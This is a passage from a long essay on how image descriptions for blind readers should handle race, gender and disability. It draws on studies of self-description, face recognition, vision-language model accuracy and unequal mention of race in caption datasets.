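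Sighted participants also doubted that anyone needed to hear about backgrounds, clothes or jewellery. One asked what hoop earrings add. Screen reader users had found such details useful for judging how professional a candidate looked or finding something in common. With only seven people, who may have been copying the examples they had just heard, the study can't show how widespread this mismatch is. But it suggests that letting people decide without guidance on what to consider gives blind readers much less than they want. A form with the question "Would you like to mention your race or gender?" could correct an oversight and still leave people free to say no.

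Blind people who describe themselves may not know what their photograph shows. Of the 21 participants in Bennett and colleagues' study who described their own posts, 13 got help from someone they knew. Kai's uncertainty about her undertones is a small example of how self-description can depend on what others have said about a person's appearance.

A carefully written description may also go unheard. The web development blog tempertemper's *avatars and alt text* advises developers to leave the alt text empty when a small portrait appears next to a person's name, and to describe the portrait on the profile page instead. This saves listeners from hearing the same description with every comment, but a blind reader following an argument about racism would have to leave the discussion and open each speaker's profile to learn how they describe themselves.

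### Who pays for disclosure

People who write their own alt text have to put their race or gender into words, and Mott and colleagues' hiring scenario shows why this can be risky. One screen reader user liked the detailed descriptions but wanted to remove race because it "creates potential room for discrimination". Another wondered whether a woman with a gender-neutral name would leave out her gender for the same reason. A sighted participant imagined that an old profile picture had shown her eight months pregnant. She would not have wanted a screen reader to announce the pregnancy on LinkedIn, where companies might decide not to hire her because of it.

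The same words can help or harm the person they describe. One participant, imagining being the manager, was glad to hear that a candidate used a wheelchair, because the manager could then plan accommodations without the candidate having to ask. A less sympathetic manager might use it to reject the candidate. Mott and colleagues did not ask participants about their race or specifically recruit people from marginalised groups, so their study provides little evidence about how the people most at risk would weigh this choice.

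People who are out to only some audiences have a harder problem. In Bennett and colleagues' study, participants who had not disclosed their gender publicly wanted to control who could read which description. Ordinary alt text can't do this, because everyone who can open the page gets the same text. A transgender man who has told only his friends must either leave out that he is transgender, even if he would like his friends to hear it, or reveal it to his employer. A platform could show different descriptions to different readers, but a single wrong setting could out him.

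He can also decline to mention his gender, and any version of this position has to allow that. But leaving out such details can mislead listeners if they then assume that the person is white, cisgender and non-disabled. People who fit those assumptions can say nothing and still be perceived correctly. As self-description becomes more common, leaving something out may also become more conspicuous, which is the pressure that Yvonne feared.

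### A name in place of a description

Face recognition seems to avoid the choice of words, because the software compares a face in a picture with stored faces of known people and reports a name. Hanley and colleagues contrast "woman" and "long hair" with their lead author's name, "Margot Hanley". A blind reader who knows her can fill in the rest from memory. The software could also add what she has stated about herself elsewhere, such as the gender on her profile.

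This was one of the features that participants in Facebook's research requested most often. The company held back out of concern for other users' privacy, then introduced face recognition for people who opted in and used it in automatic alt text. In 2021 it shut the system down and deleted more than a billion faceprints, the stored measurements of users' faces, according to nextpit's *Minority Report in Real Life*.

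A name means little to a reader who has never heard of the person, and even a close friend won't learn from the name that he has dyed his hair. Face recognition also conflicts with the control that 24 of 25 participants wanted, because software usually has to analyse a face before it can check whether that person has opted in.

Hanley and colleagues worry mainly that opting in may not be a free choice. If software might misgender people it doesn't recognise, joining the face database becomes a way to avoid a wrong label. A non-binary person has to either join or risk being misgendered, even if they dislike both options. A better default, such as calling unrecognised people "person", would remove much of this pressure, because anyone who refused to join would get a less informative description but not a false one.

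Hanley and colleagues also warn companies not to make blind users feel that they are forcing the choice on their contacts. Eight of Bennett and colleagues' participants had already asked someone who posted a picture to describe it in a comment, and four said that the large number of undescribed images had harmed their mental health, partly because friends seemed to ignore their requests. Asking a friend to give a company a record of their face is a much bigger request than asking them to describe a picture.

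Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since returned to the idea for its smart glasses. In February 2026, the New York Times reported that Meta was planning a feature called "Name Tag", which would identify people the wearer looks at. According to MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026), an internal document from May 2025 showed that Meta had planned to offer it first to attendees of a conference for the blind, and then to the general public. The conference release did not happen. Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* (2026) quotes the same document's prediction that critics "would have their resources focused on other concerns". Blind people have good reasons to want such a feature, but the plan suggests that serving them may also have been a way to introduce a product meant for everyone.

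In June, Campbell's *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature* (2026) reported that the code was in Meta's AI app. The News International's *Meta quietly adds facial recognition ‘NameTag’ to smart glasses, raising privacy concerns* (2026) identifies this as the companion app for the glasses. In February, Meta had told the New York Times that it was still considering its options. According to MacRumors, the glasses might recognise people the wearer already knows through a Meta platform, and strangers with a public account on a site such as Instagram. Knowing the wearer through a Meta platform or having a public account does not amount to agreeing to face recognition. A stranger wearing the glasses could learn the name of someone who made their Instagram account public to share holiday photographs.

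## Whether race, gender and disability can be read from a picture

If the describer of the conference photograph can't reach the speaker, the picture is the only evidence. Supporters of equal access would still report what most viewers would conclude from it, while supporters of omission think such conclusions are too often wrong. Researchers can partly measure how often they are wrong, and have done so extensively for gender and race, less for skin tone, and much less for disability.

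### Accuracy, boundaries and relevance

The three doubts that Hanley and colleagues distinguish, about accuracy, visible boundaries and relevance, have to be settled separately.

Engineers can reduce inaccuracy with better training, but training can't settle where a category ends when people disagree about it. Hanley and colleagues illustrate this with the words "baby", which Facebook kept, and "young", which it dropped. People mostly agree on who is a baby, but not on the age at which someone stops being young.

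Whether a trait matters depends on what the picture is about, who is looking at it, and their relationship to the people shown. Facebook's list of common concepts reflected what often stands out in photos, not what matters in a particular one. Facebook also reported that screen reader users want more detail about pictures from friends and family than about others.

A wheelchair, which Hanley and colleagues treat as an easy case, probably meets the first two criteria, though they cite no test of how well software recognises one. But in a photograph of a choir, one singer's wheelchair may be irrelevant. Gender is clearly relevant in a photograph of a march for transgender rights, but even the best software couldn't tell from the image which marchers are transgender.

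### Gender scores are high when there are only two answers

Most VLMs are good at sorting faces into two genders. Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) tested nine models on faces from FairFace in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025) describes FairFace as 108,501 images, chosen to balance seven racial groups and labelled by teams of annotators.

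Atabuzzaman and Thomas tested nine models on 142 faces for each combination of race and gender. Three were conventional models, which generate an answer one piece at a time. The other six were diffusion models, which start from a blank answer and fill it in over several passes. Each model received every face in a tight crop and in a looser one that kept some background, and had to answer "male" or "female".

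In the tight crop, the conventional models matched FairFace's labels for 93% to 96% of the faces, with LLaVA-1.5 highest at 96.13%, and the diffusion models matched them for 80% to 94%. In the looser crop, all nine models scored between 94% and 97%.

The diffusion model MMaDA improved most. It recognised 69% of women in the tight crop and 94% in the looser one. The looser crop shows more hair, clothing and background, so MMaDA probably relied on these to recognise many of the women. A model that works this way is more likely to mislabel people whose hair and clothes are unconventional for their gender.

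There are fewer figures for closed models, which outsiders can use but not download. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is no longer Google's newest model, on images of people from two large video collections. The model labelled gender correctly for 96.7% of people in one collection and 97.5% in the other.

But a good score on one set of pictures doesn't guarantee a good score on another. Microsoft's small open model Phi-4 Multimodal was right for 95% of the people in the first collection but 49% in the second, where it labeled more than half of the men as women. Test pictures can also be unusually easy. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) reports that every model in the study matched human annotators on gender more than 94% of the time, and uses this partly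 as evidence that most of the test images show gender clearly. Blind users' own photographs include people in winter coats, at a distance and from behind.

### When the right answer is somebody's guess

Many of these tests measure accuracy as the share of answers that match an observer's guess, which may be wrong. FairFace's labels record what annotators perceived, not what the people in the photos said about themselves. If the annotators had labelled the conference speaker a woman, the answer "woman" would be marked right and the correct answer, "non-binary", would be marked wrong. Atabuzzaman and Thomas therefore warn readers to treat their race figures as agreement with FairFace's annotations, not as a measure of people's identities.

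A score of 96% against such labels is good evidence that a model's judgments roughly match those of sighted strangers, which is what many supporters of equal access want to know. But the score doesn't measure how often appearance and identity differ.

To find out whether race, gender and disability can be read from a picture, researchers have to ask people how they identify. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) recommends that future image collections let people identify themselves where possible. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) tests how well software guesses race and gender from names. One of its three studies checks the guesses against the race that 19,998 North Carolina voters reported for themselves, which shows that such comparisons are feasible.

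The permitted answers matter as much as the labels. The services that Scheuerman and colleagues tested in 2019 misgendered every non-binary person because they had no suitable word. The studies by Elobaid and by Atabuzzaman and Thomas also allowed only two genders, and neither gives separate results for transgender people. Their high scores therefore do not measure how well the models describe non-binary or transgender people.

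Adding "nonbinary" to the labels a model can choose from makes little difference by itself. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) describes a test in which the VLM InternVL2-8B could label people in AI-generated images "female", "male", "nonbinary" or "unclear/cannot tell". It chose "nonbinary" for 332 out of 5,675,715 people, or about one in 17,000. Because these people don't exist, we can't know how many the model mislabelled, but a model that uses the label this rarely will rarely apply it to people who are nonbinary.

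The researchers also inspected a sample of images in which the model had not identified anyone's gender, to check whether they showed people who looked non-binary. Instead they found people hidden by shadows or clothes, people too small or blurred to make out, body parts and infants. The model seems to have left out gender when too little of a person was visible, not when a clearly visible person might be neither a man nor a woman. A blind user therefore shouldn't take a confident "woman" as a sign that the model accounts for other genders.

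### Race is harder, and much harder for some groups

Atabuzzaman and Thomas also asked their nine models to choose each person's race from FairFace's seven categories, with no option to answer "unclear". Random guessing would be right about 14% of the time. These are the results for five of the models in the looser crop:

| Percentage of faces matching FairFace's label | InternVL2.5 (conventional) | Qwen2.5-VL (conventional) | Dream-VL (diffusion) | LaViDa-Dream (diffusion) | MMaDA (diffusion) |
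|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 90 | 87 | 92 | 95 | 52 |
| East Asian | 92 | 87 | 94 | 96 | 32 |
| White | 80 | 84 | 79 | 62 | 35 |
| Indian | 70 | 76 | 76 | 49 | 24 |
| Middle Eastern | 58 | 54 | 48 | 24 | 21 |
| Latino | 54 | 39 | 52 | 12 | 2 |
| Southeast Asian | 42 | 51 | 36 | 5 | 0 |
| All seven groups | 69 | 68 | 68 | 49 | 24 |

The near-total failures come from some of the diffusion models, but Dream-VL, also a diffusion model, doesn't have this problem. Still, none of the nine models matched the label for more than 58% of Latino, Middle Eastern or Southeast Asian faces. An overall score of 69% therefore doesn't reliably indicate how well the best of these models would describe a particular person, because it understates accuracy for Black people and overstates it for Latino people.

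The models themselves cause some of the errors. LaViDa-Dream and LaViDa-LLaDA have the same vision component and training procedure but different language models. In the tight crop, LaViDa-Dream called 63% of Latino faces East Asian, while LaViDa-LLaDA most often called them Indian or white. If ambiguous faces were the only cause, the two models should have made similar mistakes. Better models could presumably avoid some of these errors. None of the nine is among the strongest now available, and Elobaid did not test Gemini on race. Gemini did identify the right country out of six for 83% of people, compared with between 18% and 39% for three small open models.

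Other studies report much higher scores for race, but on easier tests. According to *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), a classifier also called FairFace is right about race for 90% of the faces in another collection. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports 95% to 96% for two classifiers on AI-generated faces. That test used only four racial categories. It left out "Middle Eastern" and "Latino/Hispanic" because earlier work found that classifiers often confuse them with other categories. A describer can't leave these groups out of the photographs that people upload.

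### How often people can't tell either

A test that forces a choice can't show how often the answer should be "I can't tell". Girrbach and colleagues allowed that answer when they labelled the people in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images used to train AI models. Their software found 199.9 million people who appeared large enough in the images to label.

To build their race classifier, they first searched the captions for words linked to each of seven racial or ethnic groups. Then they had three VLMs label the people in the matching images, and kept only the people to whom all three gave the same label. They also added 25,000 images in which all three had labelled race as unclear. A classifier trained on this data reached 87.4% accuracy on held-out examples, but the three VLMs had already given matching labels to those examples.

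When Girrbach and colleagues ran the race classifier on the whole collection, it labelled more than half of the people "unclear". It labelled about 28% white, roughly four times as many as it labelled Black, the next largest group. Their gender classifier, which also had an "unclear" option, labelled 42% of the people male and 35% female, so it assigned a gender far more often than the race classifier assigned a race.

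The figure of more than half overstates how often a sighted person would be unable to tell, because most of the people fill less than a tenth of a small image and the race classifier answered "unclear" more readily than humans did. But the humans also disagreed with each other. Two annotators labelled 648 of the images, and Girrbach and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.654 between the two annotators and averaged 0.638 between the annotators and the classifier.

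The classifier agreed with a person almost as well as another person did. Better software can't raise that figure much, because it can't agree with both of two people who disagree. The annotators disagreed most about who was white, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who was East Asian or Southeast Asian. The models in the FairFace test did worst on several of the same groups, which people can't reliably tell apart either.

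### Skin tone is not always easier

Describing skin tone avoids having to choose between "Latino" and "white", but the software still has to get the tone right. Elobaid used the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types from lightest to darkest. An answer counted as correct if it was within one type of the label, because even dermatologists agree only moderately on this scale. By this generous standard, Gemini was right for 90% of people in one video collection and 88% in the other. The three small open models scored between 43% and 54%.

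Those lower scores overstate how well the models can tell skin types apart. If a test includes equal numbers of all six types, a model that always answers "Type 3" is marked right for Types 2, 3 and 4 and scores 50%. On the second collection, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Omni answered "Type 3" for 99.8% of the people, scored 50%, and was wrong about everyone with the two darkest types of skin. An app built on such a model would tell its users that nearly everybody has medium skin.

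Gemini's scores include many near misses that were counted as correct. In the second collection, it answered "Type 4" for 86% of the people labelled Type 5. It scored lowest on the lightest skin in that collection, at 63%. On a scale of words such as "medium" and "medium-dark", an error of one step could change the word the listener hears. A simple phrase such as "dark brown skin" is therefore safer than a precise position on a scale, at least until models and human observers agree more closely.

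### Disability and the limits of visible signs

None of these tests measures how well models recognise disability. Software can plausibly recognise wheelchairs, but recognising an object is a different task from recognising a disability. Even software that spotted every wheelchair, cane and guide dog would miss people with chronic pain, autism or hearing loss whose disability doesn't show in the picture. Hanley and colleagues point out that an invisible disability can bring its own burdens, including difficulty getting others to recognise it as legitimate.

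The presence of an access device is also stronger evidence about disability than its absence. The speaker's white cane is good evidence of a visual impairment, but a photograph without a cane would be very weak evidence that the speaker could see well or had no other disability.

A future test could easily hide this difference. Suppose researchers collected photographs of wheelchair users and of people standing, and labelled the second group "not disabled". A model might then score 99% for "disability" by detecting wheels. The score would help a company decide whether to let its app say "wheelchair", but it would not be evidence of whether the people standing were disabled, and some of them may well be.

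### What a higher confidence threshold costs

A company can reduce mistakes by letting software state a trait only when its confidence is high, as Facebook did, but higher average accuracy does not mean everyone benefits equally. Researchers have worried about uneven errors for years. *Gender Shades* (2018) audited differences in accuracy between groups in commercial gender classification, and *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a benchmark of face verification, still cites it.

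These invented numbers show how a threshold works. Suppose a company's software labels 1,000 people "man" or "woman" and labels 960 of them correctly, or 96%. It mislabels all ten non-binary people in the group, but only 30 of the 990 men and women, or about 3%. The company then tries a moderate threshold and a strict one.

| Threshold | Correct labels | Men and women mislabelled | Non-binary people mislabelled | No label |
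|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 960 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Moderate | 882 | 11 | 7 | 100 |
| Strict | 594 | 2 | 4 | 400 |

The moderate threshold prevents 22 errors, but listeners lose 78 correct labels, about 3.5 for each error prevented. Moving from there to the strict threshold prevents only 12 more errors and loses another 288 correct labels, or 24 for each error prevented.

The company can truthfully advertise 99% accuracy at the strict threshold, since 594 of the 600 labels are correct. *Who Gets Counted?* calls this conditional accuracy, the accuracy among cases that get a label. Multiplying it by the share of people who get a label gives total accuracy, which here is 0.99 × 0.6, or about 59%. Conditional accuracy matters most to someone who wants to avoid a false label, and total accuracy to a blind user who wants to know about a particular person.

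The strict threshold reduces the number of non-binary people mislabelled from ten to four, but raises their share of all mislabelled people from a quarter to two-thirds. This result assumes that the software is often just as confident about a non-binary person who looks conventionally feminine or masculine as about anyone else. If it were less confident about most non-binary people, a threshold would protect them better.

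Real systems show a similar trade-off. *Who Gets Counted?* tested different instructions for AI models that were guessing from names, and every change that made the models refuse less often also made the labels they gave less accurate.

A threshold can also remove some labels more often than others. When Girrbach and colleagues accepted a race label only above a certain level of confidence, the share of people labelled white went up. An image description tool that worked this way would more often omit the race of people who aren't white. Listeners who assume that an unlabelled person is white would then be wrong more often.

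### What the results mean for the conference photograph

A good current model would probably agree with most sighted viewers about the speaker's apparent gender. This supports equal access if the description reports an impression, for example that many people would take the speaker for a woman. It doesn't justify simply writing "woman", since even a stronger, more confident model might be wrong. Only the speaker can tell the describer that they are non-binary, so the results support letting the person decide how their actual gender is described. If the describer can't ask and doesn't want to report an impression, "person" is the safest word.

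The better models in the FairFace test matched the race label for about nine in ten Black faces, so a supporter of equal access could reasonably write that the speaker appears to be Black. If the speaker were Mexican or Lebanese, the same models might be wrong about half the time, and describing visible features would be much easier to defend. But that requires a model that can tell skin tones apart. Gemini mostly could, but the three smaller models could not.

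For disability, "holding a white cane" is the best the picture can offer, and "low-vision" has to come from the speaker.

Turning these scores directly into a rule would also be risky for a company. If its software named only the races it recognises well, it would often mention the race of Black and East Asian people but not that of Latino, Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian people. Even if each label were accurate enough, the company would be treating people differently because of their race.

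## Whose race and gender get mentioned in captions

Human describers often mention race for some people and not for others, even when they could easily tell everyone's race. Suppose a conference publishes portraits of 20 speakers, two Black and 18 white, and the describer writes "a Black speaker" for the first two and "a speaker" for the rest. The captions are all accurate, but they mention race only for the Black speakers, and a listener who notices the pattern will start to hear "a speaker" as "a white speaker".

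Linguists call it markedness when people treat one category as the default and name only the others. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) describes how researchers extended the idea from grammar to social groups, with whiteness and masculinity as typical defaults. "Male nurse" and "female surgeon" show that the default can also depend on the job.

A single caption can't show that its writer has such a default. *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (van Miltenburg, 2016) points out that someone who writes "a girls basketball game" may just be giving a helpful detail. To find a default, researchers have to count whose race or gender is mentioned across many captions.

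### What people write about strangers in photographs

Flickr30K contains more than 30,000 photographs, each with five descriptions by crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online), and has been widely used to train captioning software. Researchers who built an earlier part of the collection believed that workers who knew nothing about a photograph would describe only what it shows. Van Miltenburg doubted this and tested it with pictures of babies. He sorted the 697 images with "baby" in a description by the baby's apparent race, then searched the descriptions for phrases such as "white baby" and "African-American baby".

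| Baby in the image | Images | Images where at least one description gave a race | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 504 | 5 | 1% |
| Asian | 66 | 3 | 5% |
| Black | 36 | 4 | 11% |

As expected, workers mentioned race less often for white babies than for Black and Asian babies. But the difference depends on seven images of Asian and Black babies, and the search would have missed a phrase such as "Black infant". In the Asian group, some workers gave the mother's race and not the baby's. Most images of Black and Asian babies were described without any race word, so these workers seldom mentioned race for anyone.

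The pattern also appears in Dutch and German. In *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions*, van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2017) compared English, Dutch and German descriptions of 1,014 Flickr30K images. Dutch and German workers called people white only to contrast them with someone of another ethnicity in the same picture. English speakers called someone white without such a contrast in five images. However, listeners can also infer from words such as "blonde" that someone is probably white.

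The kind of person captioners treat as the default can differ between countries. Van Miltenburg and colleagues mention a photograph of a woman whom English-speaking workers called "Asian" and Chinese workers called "middle-aged". When researchers collected Japanese captions for a set of mostly European and American photographs, workers used "foreign" and "overseas" so often that the researchers told them to stop. Listeners in Tokyo and Chicago may therefore picture quite different people when they hear "a woman".

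Unequal mention can have causes other than a racial default. Workers also named ethnicity when people wore traditional dress, including Scotsmen in kilts, and perhaps when a picture was dull and they had little else to write about. *How Do We Talk About Other People?* (Otterbacher, Barlas and colleagues, 2019) removed most of these differences by using 597 portraits in which everyone wears the same grey T-shirt, has a neutral expression and stands in front of a white background. The people in the portraits had stated their own race and gender. For each portrait, three workers in India and three in the United States supplied ten words or short phrases. The table shows how often at least one of the ten referred to race, ethnicity, nationality or religion.

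| Person in the portrait | Workers in the US | Workers in India |
|---|---|---|
| Asian woman | 62% | 62% |
| Asian man | 58% | 51% |
| Black man | 42% | 44% |
| Black woman | 40% | 35% |
| Latina woman | 39% | 29% |
| White man | 39% | 29% |
| Latino man | 31% | 31% |
| White woman | 28% | 30% |

Workers mentioned race significantly more often for Asian people than for everyone else, and for Black men than for white people or Latino men. They didn't mention it significantly more often for Black women than for white people. Workers in India also treated white people as needing less explanation than Asian people, which suggests that describers don't always take their own surroundings as the default.

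The order of the words also matters for short descriptions. Among American workers, the first word or phrase referred to race for 12% of Asian women and 2% of white women, a ratio of six to one. Across all ten words or phrases, the ratio was about two to one. Asking for more words made the descriptions more equal because workers eventually mentioned white people's race too, but one-line alt text leaves less room for this.

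Mentioning one trait may also make people less likely to mention another. American workers mentioned race most often when describing Asian women, but mentioned gender least often for them, in 64% of descriptions, compared with 75% for white women.

### Racial terms in COCO

COCO (Common Objects in Context) is a large collection of captioned photographs and a standard test for captioning software. In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) selected 15,762 of its images in which people appeared large enough to judge. For each of the 28,315 people shown, three crowdworkers rated skin type and apparent gender or answered "unsure". Images of lighter-skinned people outnumbered images of darker-skinned people by nine to one.

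Zhao and colleagues then searched the human captions in COCO's training set for racial terms. Annotators used a racial term for 0.03% of the people who appeared white and 0.54% of those who appeared Black, 18 times as often. These rates are estimates, because the researchers hadn't labelled the people in the training set and assumed that it had the same mix of people as the images they had labelled. Of the captions that called someone white, 27% also mentioned a person of another race.

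Zhao and colleagues also looked for less obvious differences in the captions. Photographs of darker-skinned people were more often outdoors, which alone could lead annotators to choose different words. To control for this, they covered up the people, matched each image of a darker-skinned person with a similar scene containing a lighter-skinned person, and kept the 438 closest pairs.

Even for these pairs, software could guess from a caption's words whether the image showed lighter-skinned or darker-skinned people. With racial terms removed, it scored 61.8 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Captions of lighter-skinned people were also more positive in tone, averaging 0.073 compared with 0.059 on a scale from −1 to 1. This difference is statistically significant but too small for a listener to notice in a single caption. Listeners could more easily notice the unequal use of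 racial terms, even though the terms are rare.

### Annotators who disagree about gender

Gender words are far more common than race words in COCO captions, and annotators often disagree about a person's gender. *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (Bhargava, 2019) reports counts totaling 615 images in which one annotator called a person male and another called the same person female. In one image, two annotators called a distant snowboarder male, two called the snowboarder female and one wrote "a snowboarder".

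Annotators can also agree on a guess that the picture doesn't support. Three of five called an unrecognisable figure on a motorcycle a man, and three of five called an unrecognisable figure under a red umbrella a woman. The others wrote "person". Such captions reflect whom annotators expect to see on a motorcycle or under a red umbrella, but a blind listener would take them as descriptions of what the picture shows.

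Bhargava also found that annotators were somewhat more likely to mention gender when describing women than men. She took images in which at least four of the five captions agreed on the person's gender and the fifth either agreed or used a neutral word such as "person". The fifth caption was neutral for 39% of the apparent men and 31% of the apparent women.

This could mean that annotators think of men as the default. But Bhargava also noticed that annotators guessed "man" more often than "woman" when people were barely visible. More of the people labeled as men may therefore have been hard to make out, which would make a neutral word a sensible choice for them. Either way, "person" is a slight clue that someone is a man, since men make up about 65% of the people in these images but about 70% of those an annotator called "a person".

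### How a habit gets into a model

A captioning model learns from photographs paired with captions. If annotators write "an Asian woman" for an Asian woman but only "a woman" for a white woman, the model can learn to do the same. Developers then often score its captions by how closely they match other human captions, so it can score higher by leaving out whatever annotators leave out. Bhargava expected that her own method of reducing gender bias could score lower for this reason. *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) cites research showing that CLIPScore, a scoring method that doesn't rely on human captions, may reward gendered words even when they are inappropriate.

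A model can also exaggerate patterns in its training captions. In the COCO captions that mention both a man and a woman, annotators wrote "a man and a woman" or something similar about half the time, and otherwise described each separately. The model Bhargava examined used such a phrase in 89 of 95 such captions. It also described people as "a man in a suit and tie" when no suit was visible. The model wrote one word at a time, and "suit" followed "a man in a" so often in the training captions that it apparently completed the phrase without relying enough on the picture.

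Racial terms appeared less reliably in the models' captions. Zhao and colleagues trained six captioning models on COCO, three with older designs and three based on the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. Five of the six never used a racial term. The sixth, a transformer model, used racial terms in two captions and cultural terms in 12. The human captions for ten of these 14 images contained no such terms. For one image, the model described a crowded farmers' market as "a mexican restaurant".

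Racial terms were rare in the training captions, but that doesn't fully explain why the other models left them out. One model never used "Japanese", which appeared 69 times there, but did use "soaked", which appeared 61 times. It may be easier to learn what "soaked" looks like.

Zhao and colleagues concluded that bias seemed to be increasing as captioning models improved. Their evidence is the test in which software guesses skin tone from the words of a caption:

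| Who wrote the captions | How well software could guess (50 is chance) |
|---|---|
| Human annotators | 61.8 |
| Three older models | 62.8 to 65.9 |
| Three newer models | 64.4 to 68.0 |

The study is weak evidence that newer models are worse, but a good reason to keep checking them. The ranges of scores for newer and older models overlap, and so do the margins of error. The highest-scoring newer model got 68.0 ± 1.8, and the highest-scoring older one got 65.9 ± 4.2. The newer model trained on a larger collection of images and text scored lower than that older model. Some of the differences were also harmless, such as using "road" more often for images of darker-skinned people and "street" for similar images of lighter-skinned people. In a test of overall meaning, the models' captions differed less by skin tone than the annotators' did, which is the opposite of what one would expect if models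 simply amplified human habits.

### Newer models and captions written by AI

More recent models do use race words, but unequally. In *VisBias*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) gave several models 700 photographs, ten for each combination of two genders, five racial groups and seven occupations. Each model described every photograph 16 times, giving 11,200 descriptions per model. The models included GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of which now have successors.

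Huang and colleagues treated white people and men as the default groups and looked for words that a model used significantly more often for another group. They report that "Black" and "Asian" were prominent in descriptions of Black and Asian people, while "White" was much less common in descriptions of white people. Van Miltenburg found the same asymmetry among crowdworkers.

But the models differed. "Asian" topped GPT-4V's and Gemini's lists of distinctive words for Asian people, while GPT-4o's ten-word lists for Asian and Black people contained no racial term. GPT-4o's list for Black people did include "braids", which may hint at race. It also included "burger" and "courtroom", which probably reflect the particular photographs more than the model. These lists show which words set groups apart, but not how often each model mentioned race, so we can't use them to judge how much a listener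 could learn when a model doesn't mention it.

It is also hard to trace patterns in newer models' captions back to particular annotators. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) compares 13 captioning models with COCO's human captions. It warns that if the models have different training data, a difference between their captions and COCO's doesn't show that they amplified a learned bias.

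Some of that training data now comes from other models. Human captions and alt text from the web are often short, so developers have AI rewrite or extend them. *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2024) found that these enriched captions had more gender bias and more invented details than standard captions. Models trained on the enriched captions amplified gender bias by another 30.9% on average. Longer lists partly corrected unequal mention in Otterbacher and colleagues' study, but longer captions may not, because they can include more guesses as well as mention everyone's traits.

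Girrbach and colleagues used the model InternVL3 to describe each of the almost 200 million people their software found in LAION-400M. They chose it over three alternatives after GPT-5.1 compared samples for correctness, detail and fluency. A model can do well on all three criteria and still mention race more often for some groups than others, because no individual caption would be wrong.

Their published examples are careful about race. Most describe hair and clothing, though one mentions "traditional Middle Eastern attire". They are less consistent about gender. Two people are described as "a woman", but someone wearing a thobe and agal, which are men's garments, is described as "a person". Four examples chosen as illustrations can't establish a pattern, but Bhargava found the same one among human annotators, and checking captions one at a time would not reveal it.

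Girrbach and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that training data shapes models. They counted how often men and women in the images appeared alongside particular words in the captions. These counts predicted 60% to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP, which matches images with text, and in Stable Diffusion, which generates images. This result concerns what models associate with each gender rather than whether they mention gender, but models could plausibly learn when to mention it from captions in the same way.

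### What a listener can infer from silence

A listener who knows that describers mention some people's race more often than others' can infer something about a person's race when describers don't mention it. Suppose 700 of 1,000 people in photographs are white, and describers mention race for 2% of the white people and 40% of the others. Of the 866 people whose race they don't mention, 686 (79%) are white.

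The descriptions leave out race for 686 white people and 180 others. So when a description doesn't mention race, the chance that the person is white rises from 70% to about 79% (686 of 866).

When a caption doesn't mention race, the odds that the person is white rise by an amount that depends on how often captions leave out each group's race. In the example, they leave it out for 98% of white people and 60% of others. The odds are therefore multiplied by 98/60, or about 1.63, which raises them from 2.3 to 1 to 3.8 to 1. The next table applies other rates to the same 1,000 people. It uses COCO's rate for Black people and American workers' rate for Asian men as stand-ins for everyone who isn't white.

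| Source of the rates | Race mentioned for white people | Race mentioned for others | Chance that an unlabelled person is white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 2% | 40% | 79% |
| COCO captions | 0.03% | 0.54% | 70.1% |
| Ten-word lists by American workers, men only | 39% | 58% | 77% |
| Describers who name every race except white | 0% | 100% | 100% |

COCO's annotators were 18 times as likely to mention race for Black people as for white people, but they mentioned it so rarely for anyone that a listener can infer almost nothing about a person's race when a caption omits it. The American workers' rates differed by a factor of only 1.5, yet a listener can infer nearly as much from their omissions as in the invented example. An audit that reports only the ratio between two groups could therefore make COCO look much more misleading for listeners than it is. The ratio may still matter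 for the people described, since it shows whom annotators single out.

Naming every race except white doesn't reliably tell listeners who is white, because describers don't follow this rule consistently and a Japanese describer may have a different default. The last row shows why someone might still defend unequal mention. If every describer followed the rule and all listeners knew it, listeners could infer "white" when no race was mentioned, and describers would save a word each time. But listeners would also assume someone was white when the describer couldn't tell the person's race. Even if the rule were reliable, it would treat white people as the ones who need no explanation.

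In the invented example, many listeners would assume that every unlabelled person is white. They would be wrong about 180 people, or 60% of all the people who aren't white. Several of Bennett and colleagues' participants believed that people usually make this assumption.

### What audio describers have tried

Dicapta (2024) explains that older guidelines advised audio describers for film, television and theatre to leave out race and ethnicity unless these were pivotal to the plot or context. The aim was to be inclusive by not emphasising differences, but as a result audiences often didn't know about the diversity on screen.

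A blind writer in Fringe of Colour's *Screen Representation Through Audio Description* calls mentioning race only when it affects the plot a "colour blind" approach, and argues that it has systematically erased people of colour from screen and stage. Although the rule applies to every character, it leaves out a Black detective's race if the plot never depends on it, and listeners who assume that unlabelled characters are white never find out that they are mistaken. If describers mention race only in films about racism, listeners may also conclude that Black characters appear mainly in such films.

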